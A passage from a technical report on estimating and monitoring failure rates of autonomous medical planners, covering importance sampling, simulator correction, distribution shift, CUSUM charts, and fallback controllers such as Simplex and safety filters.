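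They also examined a shortcut in which engineers repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded that testing alone can't establish reliability this high.

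Neither argument rules out using tests to support less demanding claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that tests can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics. A guidewire planner that fails in 1 in 1,000 one-hour procedures would be on the border between what Butler and Finelli call low and moderate reliability, a failure rate that tests can establish.

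A drug pump works all day, so it needs a much lower failure rate per hour. One serious overdose every 1,000 hours would mean one about every six weeks for each patient. To rule out a rate above one per 100 patient-years, a developer would need about 300 patient-years without an overdose, for example 600 patients for six months. Such a trial would be large but possible. The calculation treats each patient's months as independent of one another, which they probably aren't.

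Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure at the aviation target falls to 1.32 years. A program that adjusts a dose every few minutes is slow in this sense, and engineers can simulate a day of a patient's responses in seconds. However, a real patient may respond differently from the simulated one.

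### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Ordinary testing spends most of its effort on easy cases. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If P(x) is how often case x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, then:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of P(x)/q(x)

Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a particular sharp bend in an artery. The planner perforates the artery in 20% of those patients and never in anyone else, so its true perforation rate is 2 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary tests, about ten patients would have the bend and about two would have a perforation, but there is a 14% chance that no patient would have a perforation.

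The developer can instead draw half of her 10,000 tests from patients with the bend. In those roughly 5,000 tests, she sees about 1,000 perforations. Patients with the bend make up 0.001 of real use and 0.5 of the tests, so each perforation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted total is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, and dividing by 10,000 tests gives 2 in 10,000, the same answer as before.

The new estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the true rate, is about 3% of that rate, compared with 71% for ordinary testing. Ordinary testing would need about 5.6 million tests to be as precise.

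The small standard error applies only to the danger she already knew about and does not rule out a second, unknown one. The other 5,000 tests cover the remaining patients. If none of those tests fails, the perforation rate among these patients could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, three times the estimate. A single perforation among them would have a weight of about 2 and would double the estimate.

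Choosing the right weights also requires knowing how common each case is. If the bend occurs in 3 patients per 1,000, the true rate is three times the estimate, however many tests she runs. The clot-removal studies have too few scans to measure how common each case is. Doctors grade the aortic arch by how far below its top the branches begin, and a higher grade means a harder turn. Of the 15 anatomies that Robertshaw and colleagues used in April 2026, 13 had a Type I arch and two had a Type II. Even if they were a random sample of patients, the 95% interval for the share with Type II would run from about 4% to 38%, so the correct weight would be uncertain by a factor of about ten.

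Driving researchers have much more data on ordinary use. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built simulated traffic from recordings of human drivers. The car under test crashed there about once every 6.3 million drives of 400 metres each. Estimating that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million drives.

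The researchers then trained the surrounding cars to make a dangerous move at selected moments, such as cutting in front of the car under test. For every moment of a drive, the simulator divided the probability of the move in ordinary traffic by its probability in the test, then multiplied these ratios to get a weight for the drive. The car now crashed about once in 310 drives, and each crash counted on average as roughly 1/20,000 of a crash. The method reached the same precision with 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer.

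The estimate is correct on average only if every case that could cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test, and in practice that chance must be reasonably large. Feng and colleagues tried a version in which the testing program learned only from drives it was currently choosing. It produced more and more crashes as training went on, yet it underestimated the crash rate. A developer therefore can't judge a test by how many failures it provokes.

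### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A developer who only wants to know what can go wrong doesn't need weights, because she can search for a failure by any means and stop when she finds one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared this task with estimating a failure rate, using a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet.

After training for about 300,000 episodes, the humanoid fell roughly once every 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting positions at random would need 110,000 episodes on average, or 77 hours of computing, to see one fall. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester would need to run more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

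To search faster, the researchers trained a network to predict how likely the humanoid was to fall, given its starting position. The final humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions from the same training run, which had fallen more often. The search program drew many starting positions, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

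The same predictor can help to estimate the failure rate. The program draws a starting position in the ordinary way and tests it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. On average, it tests half the positions with a predicted risk of 25% and a tenth of those with a predicted risk of 1%. It counts each failure as one divided by the probability of testing that position, then rescales the total. The program still tests some positions that look fairly safe, in case the predictor is wrong about them.

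The table compares the median number of tests needed to find one failure with the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence.

| Task | Random episodes | Guided episodes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a crash, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Estimate the crash rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Find a fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
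| Estimate the fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

A predictor helps much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. The estimate also depends more on the predictor. If the predictor rates a dangerous position as almost safe, that position will seldom appear in the test, and most short tests will underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker versions of the system usually overestimates the risk. They also suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones and trusting the ordinary result if those tests produce several failures.

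A failure found by searching may be common or very rare. Suppose a search finds that a planner perforates a vessel when friction is high and the target lies beyond a tight loop. The search doesn't show whether that combination occurs in 1 patient in 50 or 1 in 50 million. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either, because it may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

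One of the simpler searches in the study retested the humanoids from every starting position that had led to a fall in training. It found no falls for one of the five humanoids, because that humanoid had learned to handle those positions, but it could still fall from others. A developer who retests a guidewire planner only on its past failures could be falsely reassured in the same way.

The approach could suit clot removal and similar tasks, since developers already have records of weaker planners. For example, the jugular team's routine checks during one training run would produce about 4,000 test episodes, many of them failures. The method assumes that the final planner fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed, so it could miss a dangerous behavior that appeared late in training.

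Guided testing can also help a developer choose which planner to freeze. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of a humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was over three times as reliable as the one random testing could be expected to lead to.

Feng and colleagues later extended the search from starting conditions to whole sequences of events. They trained a network to steer the eight cars nearest to the car under test, with a reward of 20 for causing a crash and 0 otherwise. Training on all the data failed because crashes were so rare, but it succeeded once the researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was near. In one crash the network caused, three cars boxed in the car under test. One cut in from the front right, one behind changed lanes and another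 behind accelerated.

### Correcting a simulator with a few physical tests

Most of these methods need thousands of tests, so developers will run the tests in simulators. They will then be estimating the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the physical one. A handful of physical runs is too few to measure the difference. The jugular planners succeeded in 79% of simulated episodes, averaged over both stretches and both anatomies, and in 70% of the 20 physical runs. The interval around the physical figure, from 48% to 86%, is compatible with both a perfect simulator and a very poor one.

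A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses a few physical tests to correct many simulated ones. The developer runs a large number of simulated tests. She then runs a smaller set of cases twice, once in the simulator and once physically, with the same anatomy, starting point and target. Each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0:

estimated physical failure rate = simulated failure rate in the large set + average of (physical − simulated) in the pairs

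Suppose 10% of 10,000 simulated attempts fail. In 100 paired tests, each run both in the simulator and physically, 9 fail in both settings, 1 fails only in the simulator and 4 fail only physically. The physical failure rate is therefore higher by (4 − 1)/100, or 3 percentage points, which gives an estimated physical failure rate of 13%. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the 100 physical tests alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 225 physical tests.

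The pairs correct the simulator's average error, so this works even if the simulator is inaccurate. For the printed left carotid, where the planners succeeded in at least 76% of simulated attempts and in no physical ones, the correction would bring the estimated success rate down to about zero. The gain in precision depends on the simulator failing in mostly the same cases as the physical device. If its failures were unrelated to the physical ones, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

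The method also assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the cases in the large set. Each of the clot-removal studies with physical tests used one printed anatomy, so a correction from those tests would apply only to that anatomy. A developer with money for 100 physical attempts would learn more by making five attempts in each of 20 randomly chosen anatomies than by making all 100 in one.

The method helps least with the rarest failures. Suppose all 10,000 simulated attempts and all 100 pairs succeed. Under the zero-failure formula, the simulator could still miss physical failures in up to 3% of cases, so the 10,000 simulated successes do not improve on the bound from the 100 physical tests. To rule out missed failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would need 2,995 pairs, each of which includes a physical test.

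To claim more, she has to assume something about the simulator. In a simulator with rigid vessel walls, for example, no vessel can tear, but the program can still record force. If every physical perforation happened in a case where the simulated force exceeded some threshold, the share of simulated cases above that threshold would be an upper limit on the perforation rate. Thousands of simulated tests could then support a claim about perforations, but she would still need separate evidence for the link between simulated force and real injury.

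Feng and colleagues tested a real car in simulated traffic. A Lincoln sedan running open-source driving software drove on two test tracks in Michigan while a computer added virtual vehicles to what the software perceived. As in the simulations, the virtual vehicles made dangerous moves with known probabilities. The crash-rate estimate reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required at least 20 million tests.

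That result reflects the real car's steering, braking and software, but it depends on the assumption that the virtual drivers behave like real ones. The researchers varied the traffic and the roads but left weather and other conditions to future work.

Feng and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to medical robots. A guidewire would be harder to test this way than a car, which can react to a virtual vehicle without touching it. A guidewire injures a patient by pressing on the vessel wall, so the wall has to be physical. A developer could use simulation to choose which anatomies to print, favouring the dangerous ones and weighting the results to correct for this. Force sensors fitted to the printed vessels would provide a measurement to compare with the simulator's on every attempt, even if nothing went wrong.

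## What happens when patients, devices or hospitals change?

A frozen planner can start to fail more often if the patients get older, the hospital buys a different catheter, or an update alters the software around the planner. In the jugular study, moving to a second set of veins halved the success rate on one stretch of the route. Developers can train for a wider range of conditions and exclude patients outside the range they tested, but hospitals still have to watch for changes that nobody expected. Detecting these changes is slow when failures are rare. If a 1% failure rate doubles, a standard monitoring chart takes roughly 500 procedures to raise an alarm.

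### Five kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* distinguish changes in the population, in how clinicians deliver care, and in how they measure and record data. Any of these changes can be gradual or sudden. Because a planner moves physical instruments and depends on other programs, changes in physical conditions and software matter too.

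A change in patient mix can make a system unusable. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that users had to switch off a widely used sepsis warning program during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing patient population.

Friction, stiffness and other physical properties determine how an instrument moves when the robot pushes it. Every time the jugular planners failed in a printed copy of the unfamiliar veins, there was substantial friction between the device and the plastic.

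The images a planner receives can also change. In *Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to steer a catheter through a transparent silicone kidney artery, using images from an industrial camera. In a patient, it would have to use X-ray images. A planner that steers well from camera images may steer badly from X-ray images, even in the same artery.

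Clinical practice affects which patients are difficult. In about a quarter of people, the left common carotid shares an origin with the neighbouring artery or branches off it. *Anatomical Considerations for Endovascular Intervention for Extracranial Carotid Disease* explains that a catheter coming from the groin then has to make a steeper turn, which presses it against the vessel wall. *Dual subclavian-brachiocephalic artery tortuosity and its impact on procedural efficiency* found no significant link between this variant and difficulty when the catheter went in at the wrist. That study excluded patients who needed a catheter in the smaller arteries further up, so the finding may not hold for clot removal. But if a hospital switched from groin to wrist access, the set of patients who are difficult for a planner could change even if the hospital treated the same patients as before.

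Software can fail outside the medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) warned that some users of insulin pumps, automated insulin dosing systems and other diabetes devices had not received or heard alerts on their smartphones. One possible cause was an update to the phone's operating system that the device's app did not support. The FDA advised users to turn off automatic updates until they had confirmed that the app worked with the new version.

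Several of these changes can happen at once. A new catheter may slide differently and also look different on X-ray, so a hospital that sees more failures after buying one can't assume friction is the cause.

### A second set of veins

Robertshaw and colleagues had only one set of veins for training the jugular planners and one to hold out, so they varied the training veins by changing their lengths and radii by up to 20% and rotating them by up to 30 degrees. The table shows the resulting success rates.

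| Stretch | Simulated, training veins | Simulated, hold-out veins | Printed, training veins | Printed, hold-out veins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jugular vein to the base of the sinus | 85.6% | 42.0% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Along the sinus to the top of the head | 98.4% | 91.6% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Simple measurements of the first stretch did not reveal the problem. It was 225 mm long in the training veins and 212 mm in the hold-out veins, well within the 20% variation, and its tortuosity was 1.72 and 1.73 respectively. Robertshaw and colleagues attribute the fall to a junction, because the planner has to choose between branches several times on this stretch. Their artificial variation stretched and turned the veins but kept the same connections between them, so it could not produce a junction with a different layout.

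In the hold-out veins, the success rates were similar in simulation (42%) and in the printed veins (40%), but the failures happened in different places. The failed simulated attempts covered 8.4% of the route on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so most of them probably got stuck near the same spot. The three failed attempts in the printed veins covered 88% on average. Two ended at the base of the sinus, and in the third the device lodged in the right jugular vein. Comparing only the success rates would therefore make the simulator seem more accurate than it was. Robertshaw and colleagues also warn against inferring accuracy from the similar rates, because each physical rate comes from only five runs.

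The researchers attribute the physical failures in the hold-out veins to friction, and they note that rigid plastic may not represent living veins. Unfamiliar anatomy may also have contributed, since the device got stuck in places where the planner had never been trained. The study used only two anatomies and one printing material, so it can't separate the two causes.

### Training for more than one set of conditions

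In randomised simulation, also called domain randomisation, the training program draws new simulator properties, such as friction, mass and sensor noise, for each episode. It draws them from a broad range in the hope that real conditions will fall within that range. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also describes adaptive versions, which widen the range as the planner improves or adjust it using real-world results.

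Robust optimisation instead names several sets of conditions and improves the planner's result in whichever set it does worst. If J(θ, ω) is the average harm that planner θ causes under conditions ω, the two methods minimise different quantities:

randomised simulation: the average of J(θ, ω) over all the conditions drawn

robust optimisation: the largest of the averages of J(θ, ω), one for each named set of conditions

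Suppose 13 of 15 training anatomies have an easy aortic arch and two have a difficult one. One planner fails in 2% of attempts in the easy arches and 50% in the difficult ones, an average of 8.4% across all 15. Another fails in 10% of attempts in both. Randomised simulation favours the first planner because its average failure rate is lower, while robust optimisation favours the second because its worst failure rate is 10% instead of 50%.

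*A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani, 2026) tested robust optimisation on a simulated non-medical task, pushing a peg into a socket. An engineer had already designed the controller's structure, and the program chose 14 settings, such as speeds and gains. It minimised the larger of two average costs, one under "nominal" conditions and one under harder "development" conditions. The researchers did not use a third set of conditions, "stress", for tuning. The table shows two of the properties they varied and compares the tuned controller with a version that had fixed settings.

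| Conditions | Friction coefficient | Clearance on each side | Completed, tuned | Completed, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.12–0.35 | 0.35–0.70 mm | 100% | 100% |
| Development | 0.35–0.55 | 0.20–0.35 mm | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Stress | 0.55–0.80 | 0.10–0.20 mm | 58.0% | 31.1% |

Tuning also helped outside the range it covered. Under stress, the tuned controller exceeded the study's contact limits in 2.2% of episodes, compared with 20.7% for the fixed one. However, the tuned controller failed to finish the task in four out of ten attempts under stress, though it almost always finished otherwise.

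The tests before release could not have revealed this. The researchers tuned the controller eight times, and seven of the results passed a validation test on 1,024 fresh cases drawn from the nominal and development conditions. The eighth run produced nothing acceptable, so they used the fixed settings instead and included those results in the averages. Kimiaei and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence bounds from that test guarantee nothing about the stress conditions. A larger test of the same kind would have narrowed the bounds, but they still would not have applied to tighter sockets.

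Too wide a training range can be hard to learn from, even though widening it is the obvious way to prepare a planner for change. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes training robot planners in an inherited simulator that gave a gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100. Training was easy because any grasp that pressed on an object held it, including physically implausible ones, and this became a significant cause of the gap between simulation and reality. When the researchers set the friction low, planners trained from scratch learned nothing, and they settled on a coefficient of 2. They also randomised the objects' masses and added noise to the robot's observations, but neither change could have corrected the friction.

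Training cases can also vary widely in one respect and not at all in another. The benchmark in *Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation, Benchmark Environments and Simulation Framework for Endovascular Interventions* (2024) generates random aortic arches to train guidewire planners, but all of them are Type I, the easiest grade. Among 1,705 patients in *Aortic Arch Variations and Supra-aortic Arterial Tortuosity in Stroke Patients Undergoing Thrombectomy*, 34.3% had a Type II arch and 19.9% a Type III. A planner that used only this benchmark would not be trained on the arch types that more than half of these patients had.

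Adding the missing arches would fix that gap. But both methods protect only against variation that someone thought to include, and a developer who covers every type of arch may still forget that some patients have an old stent in the artery.

### Stating where the planner works

No training range covers every case, so the developer has to state which patients, instruments and settings they claim the planner works for. These operating conditions are useful only if staff can check them before the procedure. For a guidewire planner, they could include the permitted types of aortic arch, the access site, the catheter models, the X-ray systems and the software versions.

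She then tests each subgroup separately and reports its failure rate. A hospital can combine these rates using its own mix of patients:

overall failure rate = sum over subgroups of (share of patients × failure rate in the subgroup)

Suppose a planner fails in 2% of patients with a Type I arch, 5% with Type II and 20% with Type III. Its overall rate depends heavily on who the patients are:

| Patients | Type I | Type II | Type III | Overall failure rate |
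|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 anatomies in the April 2026 clot-removal study | 87% | 13% | 0% | 2.4% |
| The 1,705 clot-removal patients | 46% | 34% | 20% | 6.6% |
| A hypothetical hospital with older patients | 30% | 30% | 40% | 10.1% |

The last row is plausible because the study of 1,705 patients linked Type III arches to older age. A hospital's failure rate could rise for years as its patient population ages, even with no fault in the planner, and the formula would predict this rise.

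If the developer never tested the planner in Type III arches, the formula lacks a failure rate for them. The overall rate for the 1,705 patients could then be anywhere from 2.6%, if the planner never failed in a Type III arch, to 22.5%, if it always did. A hospital that used the planner only for Types I and II would have a failure rate of 3.3% among those patients. A clinician would have to steer by hand for the remaining one in five, many of them elderly.

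Testing every subgroup takes a lot of work. Three types of arch, two access sites and two catheters make 12 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests without a failure, so ruling it out for each combination would take 3,588, preferably each in a different anatomy. The developer can merge combinations if she has good reason to think the planner behaves similarly in them, but that assumption also needs evidence.

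The jugular study shows why subgroups must be defined carefully. If its operating conditions had specified only the length and tortuosity of the route, the hold-out veins would have qualified, and the planner would have failed in more than half its attempts. Another check is to run the planner first in a simulation of each patient's vessels, much as the King's College London group proposed for clot removal. That might reveal an unfamiliar junction, but the simulation could still have the wrong friction.

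### Detecting a slow rise in failures

Hospitals need to keep counting failures after the planner is in use, because even well-chosen operating conditions may not account for every change in patients, devices or the hospital. A program that monitors a single procedure, such as the jugular team's failure predictor, works over seconds and cannot detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Detecting that rise requires records from many procedures.

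Hospitals already monitor surgeons with cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts. The chart keeps a running score, which starts at zero and changes after every procedure:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the weights. Each is the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is at the higher failure rate than at the normal one. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

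weight of a failure = ln(0.02 / 0.01) = 0.693

weight of a success = ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.010

It takes about 68 successes to cancel one failure. If the hospital sets the alarm at 3 and the score starts at zero, four failures will not trigger it, but five within 50 procedures will. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, explain that the score must never go below zero because a surgeon could otherwise build up credit during a good period, which would hide a later decline.

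While the true rate is 1%, the score falls by an average of 0.0031 per procedure, apart from the effect of the floor. At 2% it rises by an average of 0.0039. If h is the alarm level, the standard approximations are:

procedures until detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0039

procedures between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0031

With h = 3, the chart detects the doubled rate after roughly 500 procedures on average if the score was at zero when the rate rose, and sooner if the score was already higher. It gives a false alarm about once every 5,000 procedures.

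The approximations are slightly too low because they assume that the score stops exactly at the alarm level, but a failure usually pushes it past that level. When Steiner and Woodall simulated a similar chart with the alarm at 1.7, false alarms occurred about every 1,300 patients, while the approximation gives about 920. Adding 0.23 to the alarm level in the formula reproduces the simulated figure. With the same correction, an alarm level of 3 gives about 580 procedures until detection and 6,700 between false alarms.

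*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows mathematically that raising the alarm level increases the time between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. At a level of 4, the uncorrected formulas give about 16,000 procedures between false alarms and 770 until detection. Lowering the level speeds up detection, but it is still slow. In Steiner and Woodall's simulation, the true death rate was twice the expected 1% from the start, but with the alarm level at 1.7, only 32% of the charts were above the limit at patient 200.

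### What the delay costs patients

At a failure rate of 2%, 500 procedures produce about ten failures, five more than at 1%. On average, then, about five extra patients experience a failure before the change is detected. That may be acceptable if the failures are timeouts, but if they are perforations, some of those patients may be disabled or die.

A rarer failure takes longer to detect but harms about the same number of extra patients in the meantime, because the alarm depends mainly on how many failures occur. If perforations rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 procedures, detection takes about 5,300 procedures, with again about five extra perforations. In *The Bigger the Better?*, Hahn, Gröschel and colleagues (2022) classed German centres as high-volume if they performed at least 180 clot removals a year. At 180 a year, 500 procedures take almost three years and 5,300 take about 29 years.

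Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results. Suppose 20 hospitals each perform 150 procedures a year, and a software update doubles the failure rate in all of them from 1% to 2%. A pooled chart reaches 500 procedures in two months, after about five extra failures across the network. If each hospital used only its own chart, each would have about five extra failures by its 500th procedure, or 100 in total. But if the rate doubles in only one hospital, for example because it changed catheters, the pooled rate rises only to 1.05%. The score still tends to fall at that rate, so the network needs local charts as well.

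Large numbers of cases also explain some of the encouraging results from other fields. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a CUSUM chart detected lasting falls in a program's sensitivity with little delay and few false alarms. Each point on the chart summarised 1,000 cases, which would take a clot-removal team several years to accumulate.

A hospital could also detect a change sooner by charting something more common than the injury itself. Across the 10,974 operations that Cordier and colleagues studied, 19.2% of patients had a major adverse event. At that rate, by the same kind of calculation, a doubling would take a little over 20 procedures to detect. A hospital could chart wrong branches, timeouts or high forces in the same way. This protects patients only if those events become more common when injuries do, which is still unproven for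 force.

Monitoring the planner's inputs could give a warning before anyone is hurt. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a shift in the recorded results of a blood test used by a program that predicts hospital admissions. But input monitors can miss a real decline in performance. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. Monitoring outcomes worked better when the results arrived promptly, but with a one-month delay it raised no alarm within the simulated period of about five weeks. Some clinical outcomes may take longer than that to assess, such as the disability caused by a perforation, even though the perforation itself is often apparent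 at once.

Changes in patient mix complicate all of these charts, because failures can rise when more patients have difficult arteries. A risk-adjusted chart accounts for this by basing the weight of each outcome on the patient's expected risk of failure, p. Steiner and Woodall's weights for detecting a doubling of the odds of failure are ln(2/(1 + p)) for a failure and ln(1/(1 + p)) for a success. At an expected risk of 1%, a failure adds 0.68. At 20%, a failure adds 0.51 and a success subtracts 0.18, so it takes more failures to raise an alarm when patients are at higher risk.

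The adjustment distinguishes a worse planner from a harder set of patients, but it can also prevent an alarm when more people are being injured. If the share of Type III arches doubles and the chart is adjusted for a 20% failure rate in them, it may raise no alarm even though total failures have risen sharply. A hospital should therefore keep an unadjusted chart too.

An alarm level that suits one hospital can be far too sensitive or too slow for another. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* explains that risk adjustment doesn't remove the effect of patient mix on false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a related problem with a chart comparing a clinical program's performance in patients with different kinds of insurance. Its researchers ran the chart 48 times, using three random seeds. At one alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed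 changes came from another.

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, but doesn't identify the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses charts for automated judges, which are programs that check the output of clinical AI. It recommends reviewing both the system and the case mix after an alarm. It also warns that switching off a judge may remove a safeguard, and advises verifying the fallback before release. Suspending a planner after every alarm would likewise carry risks, because patients would return to manual treatment, but leaving it running during a long review would expose more patients to whatever caused the alarm.

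The review may find that the catheter supplier changed a coating, in which case the hospital can go back to the old catheter. If the developer has to retrain the planner instead, the new version needs fresh tests, even if the regulator had already approved the plan for such updates.

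## Can a second system stop a failure in time?

A second system can stop some failures, but only those it can measure directly or predict early enough. A limit on speed or dose holds whatever the planner does, although a movement within the limit can still injure someone. A simpler controller can take over safely if engineers have an accurate model of the device, which they seldom have for catheters. A monitor that predicts failure needs no such model, but it often depends on the same sensors as the planner, and its warning may come too late for a clinician to act.

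### Fixed limits

A fixed limit, applied between the planner and the motor, reduces any command that is too large. If the planner requests 60 mm per second and the limit is 40, the motor runs at 40. The limit holds even for a badly trained planner, whereas constrained training only makes harmful commands less common on average. This protection depends on the limiter working correctly and the planner having no way to bypass it.

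The guarantee covers only the quantity that the limiter controls, which is often not the one that injures the patient. In the jugular study, the motor outside the body could advance the guidewire by up to 40 mm per second, or about 5 mm per control step. If the tip catches at a bend, the wire behind it can flex like a spring, and the tip may then jump forward faster than the motor moved.

A force limit would protect the vessel more directly, but nobody has a good way to measure the force on a patient's vessel wall. An engineer could instead limit how hard the motor pushes, but friction along the route uses up an unknown share of that push. A limit low enough to protect the vessel when friction is low might therefore stop the wire when friction is high.

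Dose limits have a similar weakness. A pump limited to 2 units of insulin an hour can't deliver more than 16 units in an eight-hour night. That amount could be routine for one patient but dangerous for another, or for the same patient after a missed meal.

A limit can also change how well the planner works. Barnes and colleagues' planner injected contrast dye every 7.5 seconds. If a hospital allowed only one injection every 20 seconds, the planner would steer much longer without a fresh view of the vessels. The planner's 15 successes in 18 trials would not apply to the limited version, so the developer would have to test it again.

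### A simpler controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch selects which one runs the device. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which backs up its main flight controller with one based on the older 747's.

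Engineers first work out a set R of states from which the simple controller can always keep the device safe. The switch then permits the planner's action a only if:

f(x, a, w) is in R for every disturbance w within a stated range

Here x is the current state and f is the engineers' model of how the device moves. If the device starts in R, every permitted action keeps it in R. When the planner proposes an action that might take the device out of R, the simple controller takes over from a state it can handle. The engineers have to verify the model, the switch and the simple controller, but the guarantee holds however bad the planner is.

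Suppose a guidewire's tip must not pass a boundary. At full speed, the tip advances 5.3 mm in one step. It may creep another 2 mm after a stop command, and the tracking program's estimate of its position may be off by 2 mm. The switch can therefore permit a full-speed step only if the measured distance to the boundary is at least 9.3 mm, the sum of these distances. If the tip instead springs forward 8 mm after the stop command, the proof no longer applies and the tip may cross the boundary. The engineers could allow for the larger jump, but the switch would then require a gap of more than 15 mm, several times the width of a brain artery.

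A safety filter is a variation on this design that adjusts the planner's command to keep the device within its limits, instead of handing over control. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution*, put an optimisation layer of this kind between a guidewire planner and the robot. The planner proposes how fast to advance and rotate the wire. The layer predicts the tip's next few positions and searches for commands that stay close to the planner's proposal and to a reference path towards the target. Those commands must obey limits on speed, on how sharply the wire turns as it advances, and on how far the tip strays from the centreline. The robot carries out the first command, and the layer repeats the calculation.

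The researchers varied the layer's weight from 0, which left the planner in control, to 1. In simulation, the success rate stayed above 85% up to a weight of 0.5, then fell from 70% to 40% as the weight rose further. At the best weight, 0.1, the system succeeded in 146 of 150 attempts across three simulated arteries, compared with 138 of 150 for a planner of the same type without the layer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the layer overriding the planner's choice of route. A filter that acted only near a limit would leave most commands unchanged, so the fall doesn't measure what is lost by making a planner safe. The effect of a weight of 0.1 on the limits is also unclear, because the published equations do not include the weight. If the weight only changes which permitted command the layer prefers, the limits hold at any weight, but if the robot carries out a weighted average of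 the planner's and the layer's commands, nine tenths of a dangerous command would get through.

In a silicone model, the system succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and never violated the vessel boundary. Twenty attempts without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%. The boundary limits position, and the study does not report force. The layer models the tip as moving in the direction it points, at a speed set by the motor. This model omits friction and contact with the wall, so it is least accurate when the wire is stuck or bent, which is when a filter is most needed.

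If engineers have no accurate model, they can train the fallback as well. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, did this for robots that learn by trial and error on physical hardware. Before the robot carries out each action, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a future safety violation and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over until the planner's proposals are acceptable again. For the physical task, plugging in a USB connector, the recovery policy learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from unsafe situations.

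The table compares SEVI with an earlier type of safety critic, which estimates only risk. The figures for unsafe events are averages per training run, and the last two columns show how many unsafe attempts SEVI's critic detected.

| Task | Unsafe events, earlier critic | Unsafe events, SEVI | Detected, familiar conditions | Detected, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 220 | 154 | 92% | 73% |
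| Fitting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 358 | 310 | 66% | 48% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (physical) | 35 | 15 | 82% | 57% |

SEVI reduced unsafe events by between 13.4% and 57.1%, and the trained planners also succeeded more often. Both versions used the same recovery policy, so the improvement came from better decisions about when to use it. Most of the improvement came from switching when the critic was uncertain. When SEVI switched based on risk alone, it had 234, 360 and 32 unsafe events, about as many as with the earlier critic.

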